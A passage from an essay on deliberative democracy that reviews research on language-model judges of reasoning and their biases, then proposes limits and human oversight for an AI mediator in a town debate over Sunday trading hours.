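The measures are not directly comparable, and the Israeli models processed Hebrew passages of up to 1,500 words with several speakers, while the American ones scored single messages. Still, a town could not assume that a model which judged reasons well elsewhere would do so there.

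Shizgal and colleagues also asked a model to derive new criteria from ten transcripts that they left out of the scoring. The six models agreed more on these criteria than on the original index, with an average alpha of about 0.57 compared with 0.40. But the new lists left out the level and content of justification and added criteria such as procedural decorum, which covers waiting one's turn and not shouting. A developer who chose criteria because models agreed on them could end up testing manners instead of reasons. Iris Marion Young's complaint that deliberation favors calm and orderly speakers would then apply to the software.

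Even a reliable score for procedure may be a poor measure of reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* draws on 1,980 simulated discussions in groups of five AI agents. The agents justified their views and respected one another about as well as people do in human deliberation. But good group reasoning should also lead participants to a shared understanding of how their considerations bear on the policies they prefer. The agents made only small gains in this understanding, mostly on questions with little ethical conflict.

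Using several models as a jury does not reliably remove their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement (2026)* tested models that judge which of two answers is better. One of the stronger judges changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and a much weaker one changed 32 percent. Majority voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

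### Political, religious and cultural bias

In *PoliticsBench (2026)*, three model judges scored a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one, with positive scores meaning left-leaning. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges clearly separated the texts, but all three placed the balanced one somewhat to the left. Either the text was not quite balanced or the judges shared a mistaken idea of the centre, and we cannot tell which from their close agreement.

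A model's general politics may not predict its view of a particular law. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with left-wing politicians. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. One model was consistent across four languages only half the time, while another was consistent 98 percent of the time. In the Sunday case, an AI mediator might give a newcomer who writes in his first language a different verdict than it gives a neighbour who makes the same argument in English.

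The evidence on religion is less direct. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models for advice on matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. The models mentioned religion less often than surveyed Americans expected. The researchers had picked the 150 questions with the widest gap from a pool of 343, so the result overstates the gap for ordinary questions. They do not infer hostility to religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that commercial models respond differently to a person considering leaving one religion for another than to someone considering the reverse. It leaves open whether this is bias, since religions differ in how they receive converts.

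None of these studies asked models whether a religious reason could justify a law. A town could test this by giving the mediator several versions of the same claim. If the mediator sets aside a divine command to rest on Sunday, it should also set aside a command to rest on Friday or Saturday. If it accepts the Jewish grocer's complaint about losing two days' trade, it should accept the same complaint from a Seventh-day Adventist.

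### Labelling, asking or excluding

A mediator could have any of three powers over a claim that seems to fail. It could label the claim (for example, as resting on revelation), ask for a further reason, or exclude the claim from the drafts or even from the discussion.

Each risks letting whoever writes the test decide the outcome. If a consultant writes that a reason need only be intelligible, the churchgoer's claim passes. If he requires accessible reasons, her claim fails and the father's passes. If he requires shared reasons, the father's claim fails as soon as one resident denies that family time is the town's business, and the dealer's claim could fail in the same way. Stanley Fish would say that the consultant's politics had settled the matter before anyone spoke.

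Labelling gives the consultant the least power, because residents still see every claim and can ignore the label. It also takes little effort and is easy to correct. But a label can informally exclude someone if neighbours stop reading when they see it, and neighbours may trust it too much because a computer produced it. A label is safer if it describes the reason ("appeals to a religious command") and does not grade it ("weak argument").

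Asking about a claim lets a resident repair it before anyone judges it, and some experimental evidence supports this approach. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

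Group discussions that followed the chatbot scored higher on the index, with about 62 percent scoring above the median for groups that had watched the video. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, which are the groups a mediator would work with.

The experiment is limited evidence for the Sunday mediator. The model that talked to participants also scored the discussions, although a second model gave the groups broadly similar scores. In divided groups, part of the gain came from respect for groups, the category in which the model's scores hardly correlated with human raters' scores. The chatbot also questioned everyone in advance, whereas the mediator would question people whose claims seemed to fail.

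Questions can also influence people's opinions. Thirty percent of participants who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy afterward, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, however, opinions in all three conditions had shifted by about the same amount in the same direction. This is reassuring about a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, but a consultant could write less neutral questions.

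Too many questions would also be a nuisance. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table (2025)*, participants found an AI facilitator more distracting than a human one. Its messages were much longer and kept coming throughout a ten-minute discussion. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate (2026)* found that most people acting as facilitators chose not to intervene in most cases. The Sunday mediator should therefore ask privately, briefly, and perhaps only once or twice about each claim. The town should also check whether it questions some groups more than others, because repeatedly having to explain oneself is a burden even if every claim passes.

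The case for excluding a reason is strongest with the retired man's dislike of newcomers. If many residents share it, a mediator that must include it may draft a justification that insults the people the rule would bind. Newcomers would then have to defend their place in the town to discuss shop hours. Asking him about his reason would not always prevent this, and may teach him to offer a better pretext.

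But exclusion makes the mediator's mistakes serious. The human comparison gives little reason to trust a model to recognise contempt for a group, and the index has no pass mark. If the mediator removed the retired man's words from the discussion altogether, it would also violate basic liberty, which protects his right to say them.

The mediator should therefore be able to label claims and ask questions on its own, but it should need the agreement of the residents' panel to set a claim aside, even if nobody appeals. It should not be able to remove a claim from the public discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* similarly concludes that language models can serve as tools for human reasoning but that current evidence does not support treating them as autonomous deliberators. The arrangement takes time, though a town will probably have few claims to set aside if the mediator has asked good questions.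 It also moves some of the danger to the panel, whose members have their own prejudices, but they can hear the resident, argue with one another and explain their decision to him.

### Holding the mediator to the same principles

Publicity requires the town to publish the test, its instructions to the model, and the model's name and version. The town should also publish how often the mediator questions or sets aside claims from different groups, and how often people who check its work disagree. Residents may use this information to disguise bad reasons. The town should accept that risk, because the alternative is to judge people by a standard they cannot see.

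Few residents will understand how the model reaches a verdict, and its explanation may be plausible but inaccurate. The town can treat the model as Gutmann and Thompson treat experts, and look for independent grounds for trusting it. People who have not seen the verdicts could judge a sample of the claims again, including some that passed, because a mediator can also err by accepting a bad reason. They would have to repeat the check whenever the town changed models. To hold everyone to the same standard, the town should keep the same model and test from the first claim until the vote.

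Accountability has to rest with people. The council that adopts the mediator should answer for the mediator's mistakes and not be able to blame the company that supplied it. It owes that answer to all its moral constituents, including assistants who commute from the next town and newcomers who cannot yet vote, so both groups should be able to submit claims, read the record and appeal.

The test is itself provisional. The churchgoer may argue that requiring accessible reasons is unfair to people who think they must base political decisions on their faith, like the believers Nicholas Wolterstorff describes. The mediator should not rule on this argument, because it would be judging by the standard she disputes. She should be able to make her case to the other residents before the town uses the mediator again.
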